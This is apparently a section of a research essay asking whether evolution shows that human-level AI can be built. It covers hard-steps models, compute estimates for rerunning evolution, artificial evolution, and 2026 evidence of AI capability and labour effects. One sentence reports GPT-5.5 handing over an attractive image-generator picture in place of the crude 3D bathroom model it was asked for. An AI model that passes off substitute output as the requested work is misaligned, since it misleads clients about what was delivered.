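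The case for environmental delay is strongest for humans, who clearly could not have lived in the earlier atmosphere. Geologists still debate whether low oxygen held back the first animals, and they are less sure what determined when photosynthesis began. Mills and colleagues have therefore shown that Carter's inference from our late arrival is unsafe, but not that every step was likely. Uncertainty about the evolution of brains matters much more for AI than uncertainty about photosynthesis.

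### What would settle the question

The most decisive discovery would be a second, independent example of one of the steps. If biologists found life on Earth unrelated to all other known life, the origin of life could not be astronomically improbable. Multicellular life has evolved more than 40 times, so that step was not astronomically improbable either. Finding life on Mars would be less conclusive, because meteorites could have carried living cells between the planets. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that any life there would share an ancestor with ours.

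According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, even fossils of complex cells from 3 billion years ago would not rule out that such cells typically take more than a trillion years to evolve. But evidence that life appeared within about 5 million years of the Earth becoming habitable would be enough to show that its origin was not extremely rare.

Astronomers can look for answers in the atmospheres of planets around other stars, where the selection effect does not distort the evidence. If life rarely begins, chemical signs of it should be rare even on Earth-like planets. If life is common but oxygen-producing photosynthesis is rare, many planets should have atmospheres like the early Earth's, and few should have much oxygen. If there are no hard steps, Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich atmospheres to be common on older Earth-like planets, along with signs of technology.

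Small, dim stars called red dwarfs offer another test of the hard-steps model. They last about a trillion years, so a series of hard steps would have far more time to finish on their planets. If those planets were as suitable for life as ours, intelligent beings should be at least 10,000 times as likely to arise there as on a planet with Earth's lifespan. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that planets around red dwarfs are hostile to complex life. Hanson and colleagues suggest another explanation for why we orbit a shorter-lived star, which is that expanding civilisations eventually fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers. So finding habitable planets around red dwarfs would not by itself refute the hard-steps model.

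### The steps engineers would have to repeat

Most of these discoveries would be more informative about alien life than about AI. Engineers don't have to create life, invent photosynthesis or evolve a cell nucleus, so those steps could have been as improbable as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think without making AI any harder to build.

| Step | Evidence that it happened more than once | Would engineers have to repeat it? |
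|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | None known | No |
| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | None known | No |
| Complex cells | Disputed fossils at most | No |
| Multicellular bodies | Strong | No |
| First nervous systems | Disputed | They need something that can do the same job |
| Learning, memory and tool use | Strong | Yes |
| Human-level language and reasoning | None, except perhaps in our close relatives | Yes |

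The evolutionary argument depends on the path from simple nervous systems to human minds having been reasonably smooth, so it can hold even if intelligent life is rare in the universe. Convergent evolution is good evidence about the middle of that path, where several lineages independently developed learning and tool use. It is much weaker evidence about the origin of neurons and the final stretch to human-level thought.

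The hard-steps model offers limited reassurance about the path as a whole. If there were five hard steps and the last produced human intelligence, there is about a 58% chance that none of the other four occurred in the 560 million years since our common ancestor with the octopus. In that case, engineers would have only the final step to worry about.

Neurons may be a smaller worry than the final stretch of evolution towards human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that computer models of individual neurons have predicted the behaviour of real ones impressively well, although the models may still lack something important. The final stretch is harder to assess because we know of only one case where evolution completed it, and the dates are consistent with both steady progress and a single extraordinarily lucky event.

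## How much computing it would take to repeat evolution

The argument from evolutionary algorithms relies on the compute premise, that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the relevant part of evolution. Researchers measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. FLOPS, with a final S, means floating-point operations per second, so a computer running at 10^18 FLOPS finishes a task of 10^21 FLOP in a thousand seconds.

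### Simulating every nervous system

An evolutionary algorithm has to test each candidate, and testing usually takes most of the computing. To find out how intelligent a simulated animal is, the program has to simulate the animal's brain as it develops, learns and acts. Shulman and Bostrom therefore estimated the computing needed to repeat evolution by counting neurons rather than animals.

The estimate starts with insects, of which about 10^19 are alive at any time. Counting each as having the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly gives a total of 10^24 neurons. This is deliberately high, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Multiplying by ten to include all other animals brings the total to 10^25. Humans barely affect it, because fewer than 10^7 people were alive before farming, and together they had fewer than 10^18 neurons.

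The simulation would cover a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed, in a single year. It would have to run a billion times faster than life, so the speed required is:

10^25 neurons × 10^9 × cost per neuron = 10^34 × cost per neuron

The computing power needed to simulate one neuron at its natural speed, measured in FLOPS, depends on how much detail the simulation includes. The models that need the least computing treat groups of neurons as units. The Hodgkin–Huxley model calculates the electrical currents across a neuron's membrane, and multicompartmental models do so separately for many parts of the same cell. Multiplying the FLOPS for one neuron by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives the number of operations needed to simulate that neuron for a year.

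| Type of model | FLOPS per neuron | Speed needed for a one-year run (FLOPS) | Total work (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Multicompartmental | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom report a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. Their inputs support the upper figure but not the lower one. Their least demanding models need 100 to 1,000 times fewer operations than a simple neuron model, which gives at least 10^34 FLOPS. To reach 10^31, a computer would have to simulate each neuron with one arithmetic operation every 17 minutes.

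Correcting the error strengthens their conclusion. They wrote that even another century of Moore's law, the long trend towards faster chips, would not provide enough computing power. At the rate they used, a factor of ten every 6.7 years, a century adds 15 orders of magnitude. The fastest computer of 2012 ran at 10^16 FLOPS, so the fastest in 2112 would run at about 10^31. That would just meet the minimum they reported but would be a thousand times too slow for the minimum their inputs imply.

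The models that use the least computing may also use too little. One of the main methods in Joe Carlsmith's study of brain computation for Coefficient Giving, a grant-making foundation, gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPS for a human brain. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons, so that is between a hundred and a million FLOPS per neuron. Human neurons have unusually many connections, so an insect neuron should need less, but perhaps not as little as the 1 to 10 FLOPS in the top row of the table.

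### Cotra's evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in 2020 for the same foundation, then called Open Philanthropy. According to Scott Alexander's review, *Biological Anchors*, the foundation wanted to know when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra's report defines "transformative" AI as software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It compares the computing needed to train such AI with six biological quantities, called anchors, and then estimates when that much computing will become affordable.

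One of the six, the evolution anchor, is the amount of computation in all animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans. Cotra's calculation, which Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes in full, multiplies three rough figures:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals alive at once × 10^4 FLOPS per animal = 10^41 FLOP

The typical animal in this calculation is a nematode, a tiny worm. Cotra chose it because nematodes are so numerous that their brains together do more computing than all human brains. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOPS each come to 7 × 10^24 FLOPS, slightly less than the worms' 10^25.

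Cotra gave this anchor only 10% weight in her forecast. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) describes it as a "soft upper bound". If engineers' methods are at least as efficient as natural selection, they should need no more computing than natural selection used.

Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is close to the 3 × 10^41 at the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range. This agreement gives limited reassurance, because both figures assume that simulating a neuron takes very little computing. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's figure works out to about 33 FLOPS per neuron. If each neuron needed as much computing as it does in the most detailed models, the total would be about 3 × 10^49 FLOP.

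### The gap in 2026

According to the research group Epoch AI, the largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It produced Grok 4, a language model released in 2025. Cotra's anchor is 14 orders of magnitude larger, and Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range is 15 to 25 orders of magnitude larger. Newer models may have used more computing, but a run ten times as large as Grok 4's would narrow each gap by only one order of magnitude.

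Supercomputers are still far too slow to repeat evolution in a year. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) puts the fastest ranked machine at 2.198 × 10^18 FLOPS. That is about 200 times as fast as the leader in 2012, roughly in line with Shulman and Bostrom's rate of progress. The machine would have to be 16 orders of magnitude faster to do that while simulating neurons with the simplest model, and 26 orders faster with the most detailed one.

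All the world's AI chips combined would not be enough either. Weng Binkai (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, a Chinese report on the same ranking, cites an Epoch AI estimate that these chips are equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100 processors. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in AI training, so 15 million of them running continuously would need about 200 billion years to complete 10^41 FLOP.

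Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, much faster than chips alone improve. If that continued, a training run would reach 10^41 FLOP in about 20 years.

The energy required makes that extrapolation unbelievable. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 10^41 FLOP would take 7 × 10^28 joules. The Earth receives about 4 × 10^24 joules from the Sun each year, according to the figure Ahuja and Schmidt use, so the run would consume all of that energy for 17,000 years. Even if chips became a thousand times as efficient, it would take 17 years of all the sunlight reaching Earth. A faithful rerun is therefore not feasible within any period that could reasonably be called "before long".

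### What could make a rerun cheaper

Engineers could save computing by not copying evolution exactly. Besides selecting for intelligence alone, they could make each test shorter. Shulman and Bostrom think it plausible that a program could judge a simulated animal's abilities with far fewer operations than it would take to simulate the animal's brain for a natural lifespan.

Skipping evolution before nervous systems also saves a great deal of computing, because the Earth holds about 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar organisms but only 10^19 insects. Both estimates already include that saving.

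Starting the simulation later in evolution would save more computing. Engineers would first have to build a simulated ape, but they could then repeat only the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. With 10^7 individuals alive at once and 10^15 FLOPS for each brain, this would take about 2 × 10^36 FLOP. That is 50,000 times less than Cotra's anchor, but still some four billion times the largest known training run.

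Hannun (2021) analyses this trade-off in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*. A simulation that begins with simple chemistry needs few assumptions but spends most of its computing on uninteresting results. One that begins with complex animals needs less computing, but its designers must specify more by hand, and a wrong choice may exclude the designs that lead to intelligence. Hannun recommends the starting point that minimises the combined total of computing and hand specification, and suggests something like the first large multicellular organisms. Because his scale for complexity rests on his own judgement, the method is more useful for organising the problem than for solving it.

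Nobody knows what all these savings add up to. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that they could amount to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. With the amount of computing used in today's largest training runs, a saving of 5 or 10 orders of magnitude would not be enough, even if the simulated neurons were the kind that need the least computing. A saving of 25 would be about enough for the kind that need the most.

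### What could make it more expensive

Both estimates cover only brains, not their surroundings. Sempere objects that neurons respond to stimuli, so a simulation must also compute the world that supplies them. The Go-playing program AlphaGo, for instance, needed a simulated board as well as a simulated player.

The added computing depends on how many worlds the animals need and how detailed the worlds must be. Sempere estimates that the video game *Minecraft* takes about 5 × 10^11 FLOPS to run. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running one such world throughout the evolution of nervous systems would add about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and a model of the Earth's atmosphere about 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible compared with the 10^41 FLOP needed for the brains. But one *Minecraft* world couldn't hold 10^21 worms. If each worm had its own, the worlds would take 50 million times as much computing as the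 brains, and the total would be close to 10^49 FLOP. A commenter in the EA Forum discussion of Sempere's essay thought that a more efficient arrangement might save six orders of magnitude.

Ahuja and Schmidt report Jennifer Lin's argument that a rerun would also need simulated senses and limbs to connect the brains to their surroundings, and a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution explored. Lin suspects that this range is much larger than any AI researchers have searched. Giving the animals robot bodies in the real world would avoid the computing needed to simulate an environment, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that the robots would have to live at natural speed, so important developments might take millions of years.

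The most demanding proposal is to simulate every molecule. Ahuja and Schmidt discuss a blogger who arrived at 10^60 FLOP by assuming one operation per atom per second, which they consider far too few. No one has given a good reason to think that intelligence depends on such detail. Shulman and Bostrom expect the best environment for evolving intelligence to be quite unlike nature, with tests designed to reward abstract reasoning rather than fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. Human-substitute AI would eventually have to handle the real world, but it could learn much of that through training after simulated evolution had produced a good learner.

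Ege Erdil tried to avoid the question of environments by treating the whole planet as a computer. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, known as the Landauer limit, so the Earth's supply of sunlight limits how much computation could have happened on it. Erdil allowed for the inefficiency of real systems and the energy that evolution didn't use, and estimated about 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced his assumptions about efficiency with the measured energy use of human brains and bodies, and got 2 × 10^40 to 6 × 10^40. They acknowledge a serious weakness in the method, which is that simulating a process may take more energy than the process itself did, because a computer has to do arithmetic that a natural process such as a storm doesn't.

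### Allowing for failures on other planets

All these figures estimate the work evolution did on Earth, where it produced human-level intelligence. If evolution does this on only one in ten planets with life, engineers should expect to need about ten reruns. If it does so on only one in 10^1000, no feasible amount of computing would be enough. Because of the observation selection effect, we can't infer from our own existence which case is ours.

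Erdil's *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* estimates the size of the correction. He takes Hanson's model of expanding civilisations to imply that about one planet in 10^20 produces such a civilisation within 10 billion years. Simulating 10^20 planets would add 20 orders of magnitude to the anchor.

A cheaper approach is to simulate one planet for longer. In the hard-steps model, the chance of completing *n* improbable steps grows with the *n*th power of the time available. If there are ten steps, running the simulation for 100 times as long raises the chance by a factor of 100^10, or 10^20, which is as much as the extra planets would have provided. The correction is therefore about 20/*n* orders of magnitude:

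- 20 orders for one hard step
- 10 orders for two
- 4 orders for five
- 2 orders for ten

Ahuja and Schmidt summarise the likely adjustment as anything up to 6 orders, which would raise Cotra's anchor to at most 10^47 FLOP.

This is reassuring only if the steps are about equally hard. If one step accounts for nearly all the improbability, the others will soon be complete, and after that doubling the time only doubles the chance of success. The correction then rises back towards 20 orders of magnitude. We can't rule this out from the dates of past steps. Erdil also recognises that in an infinite universe the number of failed planets could be arbitrarily large, so the figure of 10^20 is no more reliable than the model used to derive it.

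Engineers might avoid the correction if evolution developed everything important for general intelligence in the last few million years. Erdil suggests that this period was too short to include a hard step, although under the model such a step is unlikely rather than impossible.

### An upper bound or a forecast

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) rejects the whole approach. The essay is an imaginary dialogue that begins in 1988 with Moravec, who had just projected human-level AI for about 2010 from the computing power of the brain. Yudkowsky thinks people can predict that AGI will arrive eventually, because brains show that the problem is solvable, but that biological quantities are almost useless for predicting when. AI programs don't use computing the way brains or natural selection do, and a new method can change the amount required enormously. Alexander's review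 compares the approach to a Victorian scientist predicting the date of space travel by working out when ships will be as big as the moon.

Cotra's defenders reply that the evolution anchor is an upper bound on the computing needed, and doesn't assume that engineers will copy evolution. Shulman makes the same point in his slides, where he writes that evolution's success gives "an upper bound" on how difficult a feature is to produce, and that intelligent search should do much better. On this view, one should expect to find a way of building AI that takes less computing than repeating evolution would.

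The reply is right about the anchor, but its defenders need more than an upper bound of 10^41 FLOP, which is compatible with human-level AI next year or in three centuries. The bound also holds only if researchers know how to use that much computing. A programmer in 1976 with 10^41 FLOP would not have known what to do with it. Cotra recognised this and made a further claim, that within a few years of trying, researchers could find a way to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020 and an amount of computing between a human lifetime's and evolution's. Support for that claim has to come from AI research rather than from evolution.

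The two sides also disagree about what limits progress. Yudkowsky stresses new ideas. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Shulman, in the discussion of the essay, argued that better software has mostly followed better hardware, because researchers soon find good methods for whatever computers they have. If Shulman is right, the amount of available computing helps predict timing, but the amount needed to repeat evolution may still not be the right benchmark.

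Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits Cotra's report with foreseeing how much AI would gain from more computing, but considers its central forecast, in the 2050s, no longer plausible. The forecast combined all six anchors, so its error doesn't directly test the evolution anchor. The error does suggest that averaging an upper bound into a forecast tends to make the forecast too late.

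### What artificial evolution has achieved

Programmers have been running small versions of evolution since the 1950s, with useful but limited results. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, searched the research literature and found no program that had evolved from scratch, without human help, and would have taken an experienced programmer at least an hour to write. One system, "AI Programmer", took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi", followed by some stray characters. A program that printed "I love all humans" took more than six million generations.

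Evolutionary methods have done better when people have already defined most of the problem. For example, they are good at improving the shape of a fan blade but not at designing a whole engine. The computer scientist John Koza reported two patentable inventions from a run of almost 29 days on a thousand linked computers. Yampolskiy calls such successes optimisation, and attributes evolution's failure with software to the way programs are built. Changing one character usually breaks a program completely, so a simple program can rarely become a complex one through small improvements.

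Researchers in artificial life have a more ambitious aim, open-ended evolution, which *TerraLingua* (2026) describes as a process that keeps producing new and increasingly complex results. Natural evolution seems to have done this for billions of years, but *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) notes that complexity usually stops growing in artificial systems. Progress is also hard to judge because researchers have not agreed on a definition of open-endedness, and most proposed measures require them to decide in advance what kind of novelty to look for.

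These failures are weak evidence that intelligence was hard to evolve. Computers are at least 14 orders of magnitude short of a faithful rerun, so nobody should have expected to evolve a mind by now, even if intelligence evolves easily. The failures are better evidence against the idea that only computing power is missing, because these systems tend to stop improving, while a system that needed only more time would keep improving slowly. Hannun suggests that they lack whatever drives natural evolution towards complexity, which might be competition between species or the way each new organism creates opportunities for others. Until someone identifies what is missing, more computing may not lead to further improvement.

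Artificial evolution has recently become much more productive by replacing random mutation with educated guesses. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of programs, selects those that score well, and asks a language model to write improved versions. The model draws on the human writing and code it learned from, so it could write a program that prints "I love all humans" at the first attempt. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve found new mathematical constructions, mostly by evolving programs that then searched for them.

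Even these systems get stuck. To help them, *ExpEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extracts the general ideas that distinguish good programs from bad ones and uses them to guide the next attempts. On 11 mathematical tasks, this reduced the number of attempts needed by a factor of up to five. The result supports the view that clever search can save a lot of work, but it doesn't show that selection could have produced such a search method, which came from people and from a model that had already learned from them.

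### The version of the argument that remains

The argument from evolutionary algorithms fails in its straightforward form because its premise about computing power is false for anything close to a faithful rerun of evolution. It could succeed if a more efficient search reduced the computation by at least 14 orders of magnitude. No one has a way to estimate the possible reduction from the evolutionary record, and whether such an efficient search is possible is a question about engineering.

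The remaining argument, from problem difficulty, doesn't require rerunning evolution. The estimates don't refute it, but they show how heavily it depends on its transfer premise. To build human-level AI with present resources, engineers would have to use less than a hundred-trillionth of the computing in Cotra's anchor.

Most of evolution's computing went into finding the design of the brain, and using that design takes far less. At 10^15 FLOPS, a human brain performs about 6 × 10^23 operations in its first 20 years, by which time the person may be a competent worker. Training Grok 4 took some 800 times as many. Engineers already have more computing than a person needs to grow up and learn a trade. They still need a starting design that learns about as well as a newborn's brain, or one that learns less efficiently but makes up for it with more data and computing.

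## Whether AI built so far bears the argument out

The leading AI systems of 2025 and 2026 learn far less efficiently than a child and make up for it with data and computing power. Their abilities are the most direct evidence on the transfer premise. Older technologies offer some indirect evidence, because engineers have tried before to match or surpass what evolution produced.

### Engineered and evolved designs

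AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) lists 32 problems that both engineers and evolution have worked on, including swimming, pumping blood and storing energy. The group planned to find out how long engineers took to reach half of evolution's best performance, then to match that best and then to double it, and how closely the first machines to match evolution resembled the evolved design. Similar answers across many problems would have been a reason to expect the same for intelligence, but the project page lists no results.

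The group did measure the energy efficiency of flight. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals with ten machines. One measure is how far each travels on a given amount of energy, and the other also takes account of how much it weighs. These are the middle estimates for five of them, except that the Zephyr has only one:

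| Flyer | Distance per unit of energy (metres per kilojoule) | Mass × distance per unit of energy (kilogram-metres per joule) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 350,000 | 0.21 |
| Wandering albatross | 240 | 2.2 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.13 | 0.042 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.0021 | 0.61 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 1,490 | 111.7 |

The butterfly flies about 200 times as far per unit of energy as the best machine. It can probably fly 100 kilometres on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry, according to *flights of wonder*, a blog post that announced the original results. When the measure also includes weight, the Zephyr, a solar-powered aircraft, scores about 50 times higher than the albatross.

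Until AI Impacts added the Zephyr in 2022, the albatross led on the second measure as well, and the blog post concluded that "Evolution mostly won". A single aircraft therefore reversed half the result, and its score is hard to interpret. AI Impacts did not count the energy that flyers gained from their surroundings, which is wind for the albatross and sunlight for the Zephyr. Leaving out sunlight makes a solar-powered aircraft look extremely efficient.

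AI Impacts calls the comparison weak evidence because it covers few cases and none of these flyers was optimized purely to save energy. But it does show how inefficient a useful machine can be. The Wright Flyer carried a person, though by weight it was about 50 times less efficient than an albatross. Airliners took over long-distance travel without ever matching the albatross's efficiency on either measure. Likewise, an AI system that used far more energy than a brain could replace a worker if its electricity cost less than the worker's wages.

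### Where AI has matched experts

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured a precise limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. This conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, became the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written.

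Mathematicians established within a day that the proof is correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that the code proves that exact statement, and several independent programs accepted the reasoning. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he successfully checked both the original and a version about 76,000 lines long, which Anthropic staff and Claude posted five days later.

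Alpöge and Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis together. Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The newsletter article *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between his months of expert guidance and the 377 mathematical results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. So AI can already solve many research problems with little help, but the Riemann proof doesn't show that it could have solved this one alone. Mathematicians still have to work out why the proof succeeds. Rubinstein's draft guide runs to 265 pages and leaves thirteen of the steps it relies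 on unproved.

AI's command of theoretical physics is broader than any one physicist's. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. Many were altered versions of calculations in the specialists' own papers, so a solver had to understand the original method and adapt it. A world expert would typically need about a day or less for each, and a physicist from a neighbouring field considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run code but received no hints, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of $2.33. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of its answers wrong, but then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

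These problems come late in the research process, after someone has chosen a question and turned it into a calculation. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, AI systems are poor at choosing interesting questions and at switching to a simpler one when the original is too hard. They have not measured this, and other physicists may find otherwise.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of research judgement, the ability to choose experiments and learn from the results. It used eight problems in AI research, such as selecting the data for training a language model. A model or a human expert decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI system wrote all the code, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use one processor for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.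 They found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it would need about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run by the model cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. The best experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, but the reviewed models rarely did. The problems also came with a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although four problems are too few to rule out chance.

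These results are strong evidence that engineers can build AI that matches human experts at some of the most difficult thinking people do, but weaker evidence that they can do the same for work that is harder to check.

### How much paid work AI can do

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 paid projects that its developers obtained from freelancers on the website Upwork. They include architectural drawings, animated advertisements, data analysis and web applications. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI system receives the client's instructions and files, and human reviewers compare its work with the freelancer's. The AI succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equally good.

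When the index appeared in 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of freelance projects. By late October 2026, Scale Labs listed Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%. The best score rose more than eightfold in about a year, but the systems that had outdone experts at physics and AI research still failed nearly four in five projects.

The obstacle is usually the quality of the AI's work, and rarely its price. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that developed the index with Scale Labs, reports results for three earlier models. Claude Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring much better than earlier models had, but the prongs around the stone still looked unprofessional. GPT-5.5's 3D model of a renovated bathroom was crude, so it supplied an attractive picture of the room made with an image generator. The testers normally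 limited spending to $50 a project, or $150 for the most expensive model, while the freelancers' work had cost an average of about $633.

How long a job takes a person is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. The Center for AI Safety found that AI success rates did not fall on projects that took people longer. Current models take minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, yet they cannot reliably transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

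A better explanation for the uneven results is how easily a system can find its own mistakes. In Lean, a computer rejects every invalid step, so Claude could try again until the proof passed. No comparable check exists for a ring or a bathroom. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the index, but it overestimated the success of newer models by a factor of two to three, partly because it couldn't use professional design software well enough to inspect the files. An AI system with the same weakness won't know what to fix in its own work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that the methods behind the proof will "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". If Yudkowsky is right, progress on other work may depend on finding ways to test it.

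Software development shows how much of a job can remain when AI speeds up one part. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the upper figure, each release involved more than twice as much coding as before. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and make sure it works for customers. Some of the extra code may also have been of little use.

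Demand for freelancers has fallen much less than we would expect if AI could already replace most remote workers cheaply. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of more than two million Upwork contracts between 2021 and early 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. A freelancer's education, experience and ratings also became less useful for predicting who would be hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. This may be because AI helps less experienced freelancers do acceptable work.

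Other figures suggest steeper falls. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese report on freelance platforms, says that new writing projects on Upwork fell by 32% in 2025 and translation projects by 20%. Entry-level projects fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, but the whole market shrank by 19.1%, and AI may not have caused all of the decline. Some demand has also moved rather than disappeared. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, reports larger budgets and more hours for projects that involve AI.

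Companies acknowledge only a small effect on employees. Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026, well under 0.1% of the American workforce. The true number could be higher, because some companies don't give a reason, or lower, because some may use AI as an excuse. A lack of access isn't holding the technology back, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that about 53% of the population took up generative AI within three years. But companies adopt tools more slowly than individuals do, so the labour market will lag behind what AI can do.

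All these tests concern work on computers, and the evidence on physical work is much thinner. In The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026), Uber warns that driverless taxis could mean "less work for many drivers over the long run", but a driverless taxi can't replace a plumber, a nurse or a roofer. Robots may also be harder to train than language models. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, points out that language models could learn from the internet, whereas nobody has an equally large record of physical actions and their results. Robots can practise in simulations, but they then have to adapt to real kitchens and building sites.

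### The claim that human-level AI already exists

Some researchers think AI has already reached human level. In the Nature commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) write that, at least by reasonable standards, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

They argue that people should judge machines by the kind of evidence that people accept for one another. Erika Johnson, who summarised the argument for the University of California, lists three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next is gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discoveries. According to the commentary, the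 best language models meet the first two levels, and demanding the third would exclude nearly every human being. The commentary appeared in February 2026. The Riemann proof followed nine months later and gives the commentary's supporters grounds to claim that models meet part of the third level as well.

The argument is persuasive in objecting to a double standard, since no single person can do every job, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. But a few tests reveal a lot about a person because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who wins a medal at a mathematics olympiad can also remember last week, learn a new office's procedures and notice that a drawing looks wrong. The Remote Labor Index suggests that AI's abilities do not occur together in the same way, so an olympiad medal is weaker evidence of what else a machine can do.

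*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply on a philosophy blog, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". The change matters because many people use the longer term for machines that can take over most human work. An AI system may be generally intelligent in the sense Chen and colleagues defend but still unable to do most jobs. Aguilera Briones found much the same when testing the claim against different definitions. Chen and colleagues may therefore be right about intelligence without having shown that human-substitute AI exists.

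### What learning from human text means for the argument

A model such as Claude or GPT contains a huge number of adjustable values, and training repeatedly changes them slightly to reduce the model's errors. Each combination of values gives a different program, so training searches through an enormous range of possible programs.

If the argument from problem difficulty is right, a search of this kind can find human-level intelligence on practical hardware. AI research has confirmed part of this. Searches have found programs that match experts in several fields, using a tiny fraction of the computation Cotra estimated for evolution.

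But the models used in these searches had already learned from an immense collection of text by people, whose minds had evolved. Chandra and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 solved 46 of their physics problems both with and without web access, and that GPT-6 Astra's score fell only from 49 to 46 without it. They concluded that the models had memorised large parts of the physics literature. Torres cites a number theorist who says the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

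This greatly weakens the support that AI can give to the evolvability premise. Even if human-level intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would write textbooks and publish proofs, and their engineers could train AI on that work. They would be nearly as likely to succeed as engineers in a universe full of intelligent life. Their success would therefore be evidence of how easily a machine can learn from intelligent beings, but hardly any evidence of how easily such beings evolve.

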